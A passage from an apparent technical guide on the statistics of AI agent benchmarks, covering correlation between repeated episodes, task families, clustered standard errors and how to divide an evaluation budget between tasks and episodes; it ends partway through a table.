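Gan and colleagues also examined what happens when a guarantee does not account for this correlation. They studied how much of the human review of agent episodes an automatic judge could take over. Their judge is a small language model that reads an episode and estimates the probability that the agent succeeded. A team can then reject all episodes with an estimate below some threshold as failures, without reading them. A certificate guarantees with 95% confidence that the share of real successes among the rejected episodes stays within an error budget. The standard method for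 calculating this certificate assumes that episodes are independent.

For the weak agents on MiniWoB++, with an error budget of 20%, the standard certificate allowed Gan and colleagues to reject 98% of episodes. They then drew 3,000 random sets of tasks, with replacement, from their 32 tasks, keeping all the episodes of each task drawn. At the chosen threshold, the error exceeded the budget in 17.5% of these sets, although the certificate was supposed to limit this to 5%.

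About 16% of all episodes were successes. If the 2% of episodes that the judge didn't reject were all successes, then about 14% of the rejected episodes were successes too, which is 6 points below the budget. The standard error would be about 1.6 points if the 512 episodes were independent, and exceeding the budget would be very unlikely. But the effective sample size is 39, so the standard error is about 5.6 points. That puts the budget about one standard error away, and the chance of exceeding it is roughly 15%.

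However, this failure occurred with only one judge on one collection. With a 10% budget, the same judge exceeded it in 6.9% of the sets. An untrained judge on the same episodes exceeded either budget in about 2% of the sets, and no judge did so in more than 3.2% on any other collection. The standard certificate's guarantee also held in every simulation Gan and colleagues tried, including one designed to resemble the MiniWoB++ data. They attribute this to a safety margin in the method, which tightens the bound to allow for trying 40 thresholds. An ordinary confidence interval has no such margin, so it is more vulnerable when episodes are not independent. Gan and colleagues' own certificate resamples whole tasks instead of assuming that episodes are independent.

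### Sixty-four attempts per question

Mustahsan and colleagues measured ρ for individual agents using 64 attempts at each question, far more than most evaluations use. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, on all 165 validation questions of GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use at three difficulty levels. They also tested eight models or configurations on 50 randomly chosen questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. Another language model judged the answers, and attempts that took longer than 120 seconds counted as failures.

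The effective sample sizes in this table follow from their published values of ρ.

| Test | Agent | Questions | Success rate | ρ | Episodes | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, level 1 | GPT-4o | 53 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 3,392 | 93 |
| GAIA, level 1 | GPT-5 | 53 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 3,392 | 68 |
| GAIA, level 2 | GPT-4o | 86 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 5,504 | 129 |
| GAIA, level 2 | GPT-5 | 86 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 5,504 | 115 |
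| GAIA, level 3 | GPT-4o | 26 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 1,664 | 83 |
| GAIA, level 3 | GPT-5 | 26 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 1,664 | 41 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o with search | 50 | 63.5% | 0.735 | 3,200 | 68 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 with search | 50 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 3,200 | 99 |

The other six values on FRAMES lie between 0.62 and 0.71. For GPT-5 on level 3 of GAIA, 64 attempts at a question provide about as much information as 1.6 independent attempts.

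These measurements are valuable, but the paper's statistical advice has several problems. It gives the textbook formula for the standard error, √(μ(1 − μ)/(nk)), and says that five or more runs make the estimate substantially more stable. Later it gives the correct variance, which has separate between-task and within-task terms. In the paper's own example, where the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, 100 questions with 4 attempts each give a 68% smaller standard error than 10 questions with 40 attempts each. The textbook formula gives the same standard error for both, because both have 400 episodes.

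The published intervals mostly follow the correct formula. For GPT-4o on level 1 of GAIA, the published margin is ±8.7 points, while the textbook formula would give ±1.4. GPT-5 on level 1 is an exception, with a published margin of ±9.4 points where the correct formula gives about ±11.9. Anyone who copied the textbook formula from the paper would report margins several times too narrow. The version by Mustahsan and colleagues for a workshop on trustworthy agents also contains both formulas.

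Mustahsan and colleagues also overestimate the between-task variance. They use the variance of the questions' observed averages, but an average over *k* attempts partly reflects luck, which adds σ_w²/k to this variance. Zhou and colleagues subtract that amount. Without this correction, Mustahsan and colleagues' ρ is too high when *k* is small. For GPT-4o on level 1, it fell from 0.648 with two attempts to 0.561 with 64. They explain the fall as regression to the mean and conclude that ρ settles after 8 to 16 attempts on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest.

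The missing correction explains most of this fall. Omitting it would, by itself, raise the two-attempt value for GPT-4o on level 1 to 0.638. For five of the six combinations of agent and level, the omission predicts the published two-attempt value to within about 0.01. For GPT-4o on level 3, it predicts a larger fall than the one observed. With the correction, the estimate would be about right on average even with two attempts, though still imprecise with few questions. At 64 attempts, the correction changes ρ by less than 0.01, so the values in the table are sound.

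### Why a high ρ doesn't mean a reliable score

Mustahsan and colleagues call a ρ of at least 0.75 "good reliability" and a ρ below 0.5 "poor reliability", and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if ρ rises as well. These labels come from research on measurements such as medical tests. A test meant to tell patients apart should have a high ρ, because then most of the variation in results comes from real differences between patients. In an agent evaluation, tasks take the place of patients. A high ρ means that a single attempt at each task is good evidence of which tasks the agent can solve, but it doesn't mean that the average score is precise.

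When ρ is high, repeated passes do less to narrow the margin of error on an agent's average score. Mustahsan and colleagues describe two agents with 73% accuracy, one with ρ = 0.66 and one with ρ = 0.30, and consider the first more reliable. Suppose each attempts 50 tasks. After one pass, both scores have a margin of error of about ±12 points as estimates of accuracy on new tasks. After 64 passes, the margin is ±10 points for the agent with the higher ρ and ±7 for the other.

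A high ρ also does not show that an agent is consistent. On level 3 of GAIA, ρ was 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5. The researchers interpret this as a dramatic improvement in consistency, but their figures imply that GPT-4o was more consistent. Its within-task variance was about 0.044, compared with 0.094 for GPT-5, so two attempts at the same question would have different outcomes about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 19% of the time for GPT-5. GPT-4o was more consistent because it almost always failed, and its ρ was low because its success rates hardly differed between questions.

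### Why ρ depends on both the agent and the tasks

The value of ρ depends on both the agent and the tasks. On the 99 programming problems that Zhou and colleagues used, ρ was 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo and 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-4o with search, it was 0.304 on level 3 of GAIA and 0.735 on FRAMES.

Adding trivial and impossible tasks raises ρ without any change in the agent. Suppose an evaluation has 50 tasks and the agent has a 50% chance on each, so ρ is zero. The evaluator adds 25 tasks that the agent always solves and 25 that it never solves. The average success rate is still 50%, but half of the variance now comes from differences between tasks, so ρ is 0.5. If the evaluator adds 100 tasks of each kind instead, ρ is 0.8, which counts as good reliability on the medical scale, although the agent is still as unpredictable on the original 50 tasks. Faulty tasks that no agent can solve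 raise ρ in the same way.

Combining groups with different average scores has a similar effect. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, which groups results by agent configuration, subtracts each task's mean score before combining the tasks. Otherwise, differences between tasks would have looked like differences between configurations, and the combined correlation would have been higher than in any single task.

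An evaluator who takes ρ from another study therefore needs one with a similar agent, settings and mix of task difficulty. Zhou and colleagues, for example, obtained most of their values at a temperature of 0.3, and they expect repetition to help more on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty. The choice of ρ greatly changes the effective sample size. With 50 tasks and ten episodes each, it is 135 if ρ is 0.3, but only 61 if ρ is 0.8.

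## Which tasks count as independent

Different tasks give independent results only if they have nothing important in common. Many come from the same code repository, use the same database or follow the same policy document. An agent that misunderstands how Django loads its settings, for example, may fail several Django issues for that one reason. An agent tends to succeed or fail on such tasks together, much as it does on repeated episodes of one task, so the number of tasks can also overstate the evidence.

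A group of tasks like this is a *task family*. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, tasks in one application form a family because they share menus and navigation patterns. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that confidence intervals that ignore this overlap can miss the true value more than half the time. Other families come from a generator, such as *ClawForge* (2026), which produces command-line tasks by filling slots such as city, recipient and due date in a scenario template. In τ-bench, all airline tasks use the same policy and database. Tasks written by the same person can also form a family, for example if that person tends to set the same kind of trap.

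### What families do to the margin of error

When tasks come in families, the between-task variance σ_b² has two parts: differences between the families' average success rates (σ_f²) and differences between tasks within a family (σ_t²). With F families of equal size, *n* tasks in total and *k* episodes per task,

variance of the score = σ_f²/F + σ_t²/n + σ_w²/(nk)

Only new families reduce the first term. More tasks from the same families reduce the other two.

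Suppose an evaluation has 120 tasks in 12 families of ten, with one episode per task, and the results of two tasks in the same family have a correlation of 0.3. The formula for the design effect is the same as for repeated episodes, with tasks in place of episodes and families in place of tasks. It gives 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 120 tasks measure the agent's score about as precisely as 32 independent tasks would. The table compares this design with others for an agent that scores 50%.

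| Families | Tasks per family | Total tasks | Effective number of tasks | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 32 | ±17.2 points |
| 12 | 20 | 240 | 36 | ±16.4 points |
| 12 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 40 | ±15.5 points |
| 24 | 5 | 120 | 55 | ±13.3 points |
| 60 | 2 | 120 | 92 | ±10.2 points |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 120 | ±8.9 points |

Doubling the number of tasks in each family narrows the margin by less than a point, while spreading the original 120 tasks over 60 families narrows it by 7 points.

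### Choosing the level

A task can belong to families at several levels at once. An issue belongs to a repository, the repository belongs to a programming language, and all the issues belong to one benchmark. An evaluator can choose a level in four steps.

1. For each task, record everything it shares with others: repository, application, template, database, policy document, author and, for a machine-made variant, the original.
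2. Decide what will be new when someone relies on the score. If only the issues will be new, group by task. If the repositories will be new too, group by repository.
3. Put all tasks that share the chosen feature into one family. Lower levels need no separate correction, because a family's results already include the variation between its tasks and episodes.
4. Calculate the standard error at the task level and at each higher level, and report the results side by side with the number of groups.

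If the groupings cross, as when one author writes tasks for several repositories, reporting the largest of the standard errors is a simple approximation.

Anthropic recommends grouping tasks by the unit of randomization, meaning the unit that the benchmark's builders sampled first. If they picked repositories and then took issues from each, the unit is the repository. One paper may need several levels of grouping for different measures. *Continue or Restart?* (2026), a study of predicting early whether a coding agent will fail, resamples repositories for measures that pool all tasks, but resamples tasks for a measure that compares only attempts at the same task.

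When a claim is about agentic work in general, each benchmark counts as one family of tasks. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analyzed results from nine benchmarks and estimated how reliably such tests rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability was 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with all nine. A model may be unusually good at the kind of work in one benchmark, and adding tasks from that benchmark only measures this advantage more precisely.

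### Miller's clustered standard error

Miller gives a formula that estimates the effect of families directly from the scores, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the correlation in advance:

clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the score of task *i* in family *c* (averaged over its episodes), and s̄ is the overall average. The sum runs over all pairs of different tasks within each family. If two tasks in a family both score above average or both score below it, the product of their deviations from s̄ is positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within a family are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

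A shorter calculation gives the same result, apart from a negligible correction. It starts with the difference between each task's score and the overall average. These differences are added within each family, and each family's total is squared. Dividing the square root of the sum of these squares by *n* gives the clustered standard error. Suppose four families have two tasks each, and the agent solves both tasks in two families and neither in the others. The family totals are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Their squares add up to 4, so the clustered standard error is √4/8, or 25 percentage points. Treating the eight tasks as independent would give about 18 points. To compare two agents, Miller applies the same calculation to the difference between their scores on each task.

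Miller tried the formula on three sets of questions, using Anthropic's models:

| Question set | Questions | Families | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

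Squaring the ratio gives the design effect, which is about 3.5 for MGSM. With ten versions of each problem, that implies a correlation of about 0.28, close to the 0.3 in the example above. RACE-H has few questions per passage, and they are only weakly related. All three are question-answering tests in which the model doesn't act on anything, so these ratios may not hold for agents.

### Measurements on agent benchmarks

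Measurements on agents are scarce, but one shows an effect almost as large as on DROP. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents break EU law while carrying out harmless-looking requests. They wrote 60 requests and used a language model to expand them to 600. For six of the seven models tested, the clustered interval was 2.5 to 3 times as wide as the ordinary one. Kimi K2, for example, acted legally 45.4% of the time, with an ordinary interval of 43% to 48% and a clustered one of 37% to 53%. At these ratios, the 600 requests give as much precision as about 65 to 100 independent ones, not many more than the 60 originals.

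A comparison of two agents can also look different at the task level and the family level. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changed the software around a coding agent to shorten old tool results as the model's context window filled up. On 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. The new version solved 34 tasks that the old one didn't, and failed to solve 5 that the old one did. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

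Lewis then averaged the differences within each repository. On SWE-bench Verified, the new version did better in six of the 11 repositories, worse in none and the same in five. After a correction for testing six results, the p-value was 0.0625, just above the usual limit of 0.05. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks, the new version did better in all 11 repositories, with a corrected p-value of 0.006. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is clear for issues like those tested, but the evidence that it extends to other repositories is much weaker than one would expect from 169 tasks.

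### How many families real benchmarks have

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from only 12 repositories. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists 231 tasks from Django, 75 from the mathematics library SymPy, and one from the web framework Flask.

Other coding benchmarks range from using a single repository to using a different one for every task. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) introduces two task sets, CropChat and CropEnterprise, and all of CropEnterprise comes from one repository. The benchmark in *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) uses each repository only once. *RealSWE* (2026) selects tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro and rewrites them to read like real users' requests. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that build and change games in Roblox Studio. Its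 113 tasks start from eleven game files, but for 43 of the tasks the file is an almost empty world, so sharing it may matter little.

Outside coding, *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) analyzed 585 tasks from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps. AppWorld's designers made three tasks from each scenario, so the 585 tasks come from 195 scenarios. Huang also used 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks from the τ-bench series.

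| Benchmark | Tasks | Families | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 repositories | Largest has 46% |
| RealSWE | 381 | 21 repositories | Largest has 12% |
| CropChat | 242 | 61 repositories | Two largest have 32% |
| CropEnterprise | 56 | 1 repository | All in one |
| Reusable code primitives | 522 | 522 repositories | One task each |
| OpenGameEval | 113 | 11 game files | 38% start from an almost empty world |
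| AppWorld | 585 | 195 scenarios | Three tasks each |
| τ-bench series | 278 | 3 domains | Airline has 18% |

### Very unequal families

The number of families is misleading when one is much larger than the rest. *RealSWE* therefore calculates an effective number of repositories,

N_eff = 1 / Σ p_i²

where p_i is the share of tasks from repository *i*. Twelve equal repositories would give 12. With Yu and colleagues' counts, SWE-bench Verified has an effective number of only 3.9, compared with 13.9 for RealSWE. The design effect for families of any size follows from this number:

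design effect = 1 + (n/N_eff − 1) × correlation within families

For SWE-bench Verified, n/N_eff is about 129, so even a weak correlation matters. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) measured correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 within repositories for three aspects of coding agents' behavior. None of these aspects was the success rate, but the values suggest a plausible size for its correlation. At 0.08, SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks would be worth about 44 independent tasks for a claim about other repositories, and RealSWE's 381 tasks would be worth about 120.

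When families differ in size, evaluators also have to choose between averaging over tasks and averaging over repositories. An average over tasks gives Django 46% of the weight, which suits a team whose work has a similar mix. An average over repositories gives Flask's one task as much weight as Django's 231, so one lucky episode on that task can raise the score by 8 points. Recalculating the score without the largest family shows how much the result depends on it. *WorkWorlds* (2026), which scores agents on many criteria within eight office tasks, recalculates its results with each task left out in turn. If the result depends on Django, the evaluation should also report Django's score separately.

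### Three or four families

The clustered standard error is unreliable when there are very few families. In the example with four families of two tasks, suppose the agent had solved one task in each family. The deviations from the mean score would sum to zero within every family, so the clustered standard error would be zero, even though a score from eight tasks is still uncertain. A clustered standard error close to the ordinary one is therefore weak evidence that the families don't matter.

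Resampling whole families has the same weakness. In Lewis's comparison on SWE-bench Verified, the interval for the gain in complete solutions was 10.7 to 23.7 points when he resampled tasks and 9.6 to 20.1 when he resampled repositories. The second interval is narrower, but 11 repositories are too few to show that it is more precise. In simulations for *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023), a common type of 95% interval from resampled clusters contained the true value only 82% of the time with 25 clusters. Those intervals were for a correlation, so the figure may differ for a success rate, which is an average.

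Tests that count how many families favor each agent avoid this problem but need enough families. If all families favor the same agent, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25 with three families, 0.125 with four and 0.031 with six. Such a test therefore can't find a significant difference across the three domains of the τ-bench series, however many tasks each domain contains.

*When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) resamples tasks for its main results on SWE-bench Verified. It resamples repositories only as an additional check, because there are just 12 and one contains 46% of the tasks. Resampling tasks is reasonable if the claim covers only further issues from the same repositories. An evaluator with three or four task families should likewise state that the claim covers only those families, and report each family's score. A claim about other families requires testing on more families.

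### Paraphrases and random seeds

A new random seed for the language model only produces another episode of the same task. A new seed for a task generator may change the customer's name, the date or the contents of a database. The different starting state makes this a new task, but it belongs to the same family as the others from its template. A paraphrased task also belongs to the same family as its original. *RealSWE* groups each original problem with its rewritten versions, so it counts 381 task families however many versions it produces.

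An evaluator can measure how much a variant adds by running a pilot. If an agent's results on two variants are as strongly correlated as its results on two attempts at the same variant, the variants are no better than extra episodes. If the correlation is no stronger than between unrelated tasks, the variants are as good as new tasks. Changing a recipient's name will usually be close to running an extra episode, but changing a due date so that the agent has to cancel another appointment may be closer to adding a new task.

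Even good variants can't show how an agent would do on other templates. *AstronOS* (2026) uses ten task instances, generated from two templates and repeated three times each, to test a system for running long agent tasks. The paper groups repetitions by instance, but says that ten instances from two templates are too few to represent real software development. It therefore presents its intervals as descriptions of these instances and makes no general claim of significance.

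### When the task level is enough

Grouping by family is unnecessary if the evaluation includes every family that matters. Suppose the 12 families in the earlier example are a company's 12 products, and the company will use the agent only on those. Future requests will be new, but they will all concern these products, so the between-family term σ_f²/F disappears. If each product's share of the test matches its share of future requests, the margin is about ±7.5 points instead of ±17.2. This is smaller than the ±8.9 points for 120 unrelated tasks because the test can't include too many easy or hard products by chance.

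In 2022, the economists Alberto Abadie, Susan Athey, Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge argued that whether to use clustered standard errors depends on how the data were sampled and whether the population contains groups that the sample lacks. They argued that correlation within groups is not by itself a reason to cluster. Clustering when it isn't needed can make the standard error far too large.

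The argument applies to a company that builds its own test, but rarely to readers of a public leaderboard. An airline that tests an agent with its own policy and database has only one family of tasks, but it can count 50 varied requests as 50 tasks because that family is the one it cares about. For an airline with different rules, the same 50 requests only show how the agent does under one policy.

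## Calculating how many tasks and how many episodes per task

To estimate how an agent would do on new tasks, an evaluator can calculate the number of tasks needed from the margin of error that the decision allows. To compare two agents, the evaluator starts from the smallest difference worth detecting. Both calculations use the variances from the earlier formulas. The evaluator then divides the budget between tasks and episodes based on their costs.

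### The margin for one agent

The variance of a score for new tasks is p(1 − p)/n × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k], where p is the agent's expected success rate. The 95% margin h is 1.96 times the square root of this. Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k] / h²

If p is unknown, 0.5 is the safe choice because it gives the largest *n*. Suppose ρ is also 0.5 and the evaluator wants a margin of 10 points. The part of the formula outside the bracket is then 96.04, which is multiplied by the bracket. With one episode per task, the bracket is 1, so the evaluation needs 97 tasks. With five episodes per task, it is 0.6, which gives 58 tasks and 290 episodes. Even with unlimited episodes per task, it is 0.5, so the evaluation still needs 49 tasks.

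The next table turns the calculation around and shows the margin for a given number of tasks, again with p and ρ at 0.5.

| Tasks | One episode each | Five episodes each | Unlimited episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31.0 points | ±24.0 points | ±21.9 points |
| 20 | ±21.9 points | ±17.0 points | ±15.5 points |
| 50 | ±13.9 points | ±10.7 points | ±9.8 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±7.6 points | ±6.9 points |
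| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±3.4 points | ±3.1 points |

With 10 or 20 tasks the real margins are somewhat wider.

Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, so a margin of 5 points requires 385 tasks with one episode each. Only the one-episode column holds for any ρ. With 100 tasks and five episodes each, for example, the margin is 6.5 points if ρ is 0.3 and 9.0 points if ρ is 0.8.

The formula gives the number of independent tasks. If the tasks come in families of ten with a design effect of 3.7, as in the earlier example, a 10-point margin requires about 360 tasks in 36 families instead of 97 unrelated tasks.

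When the claim is about a specific list of tasks, *n* is fixed, so the evaluator solves for the number of episodes per task, *k* = 1.96² × σ_w²/(n × h²). With 50 tasks and a within-task variance of 0.125, a margin of ±3 percentage points requires 11 episodes per task.

### Two agents on the same tasks

Most evaluations compare agents. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks a comparison needs, based on the difference between the agents' scores on each task. Let D_i be agent A's average score on task i minus agent B's.

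1. The agents' true success rates on a task differ by p_A − p_B. Across tasks, this difference has a variance ω², which equals the two between-task variances added together minus twice the covariance of p_A and p_B. If the same tasks are hard for both agents, the covariance is large and ω² is small.
2. Chance within episodes adds σ_A²/k + σ_B²/k, where σ_A² and σ_B² are the agents' within-task variances. Nothing cancels here, because the agents' episodes are independent of each other.
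3. Averaging over *n* tasks divides the total by *n*. The square root is the standard error of the difference.
4. A test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short half the time. To exceed the threshold 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger.

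The smallest difference δ that the evaluation detects with 80% power is therefore 2.8 standard errors. This is the *minimum detectable difference*. Solving for *n* gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/k + σ_B²/k) / δ²

The formula for the number of passes that Bjarnason and colleagues use is the same calculation without ω².

Miller calculates how many questions are needed to detect a 3-point difference between two models whose success rates are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 across questions. Assuming no within-task variance and taking ω² to be 1/9, he gets 969 and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. But each between-task variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so ω² should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, which reduces the answer to 727. For agents, 1,000 tasks are still too few under Miller's other assumptions, because episodes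 pass or fail partly by chance. With one episode per task, each agent adds a within-task variance of 1/6, which raises the number of tasks to about 3,600.

An evaluator usually doesn't know ω² in advance. Wang's rule of thumb, based on measurements of many pairs of models, is that with one episode per task, the variance of D is close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single agent's outcomes. A simple model explains the rule. Suppose two agents have the same success rate on each task, and these rates follow a U-shaped beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, so that most tasks are either easy or hard for both. Then ρ is 0.5 for each agent, ω² is zero, and the two within-task variances add up to p(1 − p).

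At p = 0.5 the rule gives a variance of 0.25 per task, which the second column of the table uses. The other columns show the effect of running five episodes per task, first if the choice of tasks accounts for half of that variance and then if it accounts for none.

| Tasks | One episode | Five episodes, half from tasks | Five episodes, none from tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points | 15 points | 9 points |
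| 100 | 14 points | 11 points | 6 points |
| 500 | 6 points | 5 points | 3 points |

An evaluation with 50 tasks and one episode per task will usually miss a 10-point improvement. Detecting a 5-point improvement takes about 785 tasks, and a 2-point improvement about 4,900.

With one episode per agent, D is 1, 0 or −1 on each task, so its variance is the share of tasks on which the agents disagree, minus δ². Anyone with results for two similar agents can count the disagreements instead of using the rule of thumb. In Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design*, detecting a 2-point difference takes 4,904 tasks if the models disagree on 25% of them and 1,372 if they disagree on 7%. The two versions of a coding agent that Lewis compared disagreed on 39 of 169 tasks, which implies a variance of 0.20. Wang's rule gives 0.22 for their average success rate of 34%.

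These calculations require both agents to attempt the same tasks. If each agent gets its own random set, the covariance is zero and the variance is about 2p(1 − p). Sabr Research calculates that the smallest difference a 500-task comparison can detect is 8.8 points when analyzed without the pairing, compared with about 6 points in the table.

Someone who only wants to predict which agent a complete benchmark would favor can sometimes run only some of its tasks. Huang replayed public results in random order and looked for the smallest share of tasks that usually led to the same conclusion as the full set, allowing at most 5% wrong conclusions of either kind and at most 25% undecided comparisons. AppWorld needed 15% of its tasks, the τ-bench series 25% and SWE-bench Verified 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from the same source, even 95% left too many comparisons undecided. These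 shares apply to a fixed list of tasks and to the agents on those leaderboards, so they can't replace a power calculation for new tasks.

### When only episodes cost money

If finished tasks are plentiful and the evaluator pays only for episodes, the budget fixes the total number of episodes, *nk*, and therefore the within-task term σ_w²/(nk). Only the between-task term σ_b²/n still depends on how the evaluator divides the episodes among tasks, and it is smallest when every episode uses a new task. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves the same result for machine-made variants of a coding task and recommends running the agent once on each variant.

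The 68% reduction in standard error that Mustahsan and colleagues calculated for 100 tasks instead of 10, with 400 episodes either way, assumes a ratio of five between the two variances. That means a ρ of 0.83, higher than any value they measured themselves. In units of the within-task variance, the two designs compare as follows:

- 100 tasks with four episodes: 5/100 + 1/400 = 0.0525
- 10 tasks with 40 episodes: 5/10 + 1/400 = 0.5025

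The square root of 0.0525/0.5025 is 0.32, so the 68% reduction in standard error is correct. The reduction hardly depends on the assumed ratio. At ρ = 0.5, the variances are 0.0125 and 0.1025 and the reduction is 65%. At ρ = 0.30, the lowest measured value, it is 61%. The reduction stays large because the 100-task design has ten times as many tasks, and with only 10 tasks the between-task term exceeds the rest of the variance unless ρ is very small. Running 400 tasks once each would lower the standard error by another 37% at ρ = 0.5, so 100 tasks with four episodes each isn't the best use of 400 episodes.

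Ning, Li and Kong (2026) tested this on a real comparison in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*. Their agent answers factual questions by searching a collection of web pages four times and reading five of the documents it finds. One version plans all its searches from the question alone, while the other uses earlier results to plan the next search. The researchers compared the two versions with three designs, each using about 34 million tokens. They scored answers by word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

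| Questions | Search attempts per question | Answers per attempt | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

The design with the most questions was the most precise. If the additional attempts and answers had added no precision, its standard error would have been 18% lower than that of the second design and 38% lower than that of the third. It was actually 13% and 33% lower, so repetition helped a little. Per dollar, more questions still beat more search attempts when searches cost up to a dollar per thousand, but Ning and colleagues couldn't tell whether more questions beat more answers. They also tested only one pair of search methods, with existing questions that cost them nothing to write.

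Adding tasks before episodes is possible only until the tasks run out. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) simulated budgets for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to add questions first. Once all 200 available questions were in use, that approach couldn't reduce the error any further, but varying the wording of the prompt could. For an agent on a public benchmark, the corresponding step is to run every task once and spend the rest of the budget on further passes.

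### When tasks cost money too

A good agent task needs a working environment, a reference solution, a reliable scoring program and a review. Suppose each task costs C_t to build and each episode costs C_e to run. A budget B then pays for n = B/(C_t + kC_e) tasks. Putting this into the variance formula gives:

variance of the score = p(1 − p)/B × (C_t + kC_e) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Multiplying out the last two factors leaves two terms that depend on *k*. One is kC_eρ, which grows with *k* because money spent on episodes is no longer available for tasks. The other is C_t(1 − ρ)/k, which shrinks as repetition averages out the luck in each episode. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

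k* = √[(C_t/C_e) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Suppose a company wants to test an agent on its own software. Each task takes an engineer a few hours, which costs $200. Each episode costs $2, and ρ is 0.5. Then k* is √100 = 10, and a budget of $22,000 buys 100 tasks with ten episodes each. The table shows what the same budget buys with other values of *k*, for an agent with a 50% success rate.

| Episodes per task | Tasks | Total episodes | 95% margin |
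|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 | ±9.4 points |
| 3 | 106 | 318 | ±7.8 points |
| 5 | 104 | 520 | ±7.4 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | ±7.3 points |
| 20 | 91 | 1,820 | ±7.4 points |
| 50 | 73 | 3,650 | ±8.2 points |

Running each task only once would be a mistake here, because the money saved would let the company build only eight more tasks. The margin of error is almost the same for any number of episodes per task from five to 20.

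Zhou and colleagues derive the same formula. In their programming test, the within-task variance was about 0.28 times the between-task variance, so repeating problems is worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt. The five attempts they used would be the best choice if a problem cost about 88 times as much as an attempt. They too find that the exact number of attempts matters little. If problems were ten times more expensive than that, using five attempts would make the interval 1.3% wider than the best number would, and if problems were ten times cheaper, 9% wider.

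The formula assumes that each task is built to test only one agent. A company that will test ten agents on the same tasks should divide C_t by ten, because it builds each task once but pays for episodes with every agent. In the example, that lowers k* from 10 to about 3. A benchmark that many teams will use for years should have many tasks and few episodes per task, even if each task is expensive to build.

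### Why repeats pay more in comparisons

Repeating each task is more valuable when you compare two similar agents. Much of the between-task variation then cancels, but the luck in individual episodes remains, and repetition reduces it.

Wang measured within-task and between-task noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. In paired comparisons, the within-task noise was usually larger. One of his examples compares two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The table gives the smallest observed difference that would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

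| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing and averaging each reduce the standard error somewhat, and together they reduce it by a factor of three to six. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 1.4 times the figure in the last column.

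In his second example, on coding agents, Wang compared two models trained differently from the same starting checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training). With one attempt at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, one model led by 1.7 standard errors, which isn't significant. Averaging each model's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors, which would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

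Wang's published results for 150 models on this benchmark show how different the situation is for a score and for a difference. The last row follows from the two above it.

| | One model's score | Difference between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error after one pass | 2.2 points | 1.9 points |
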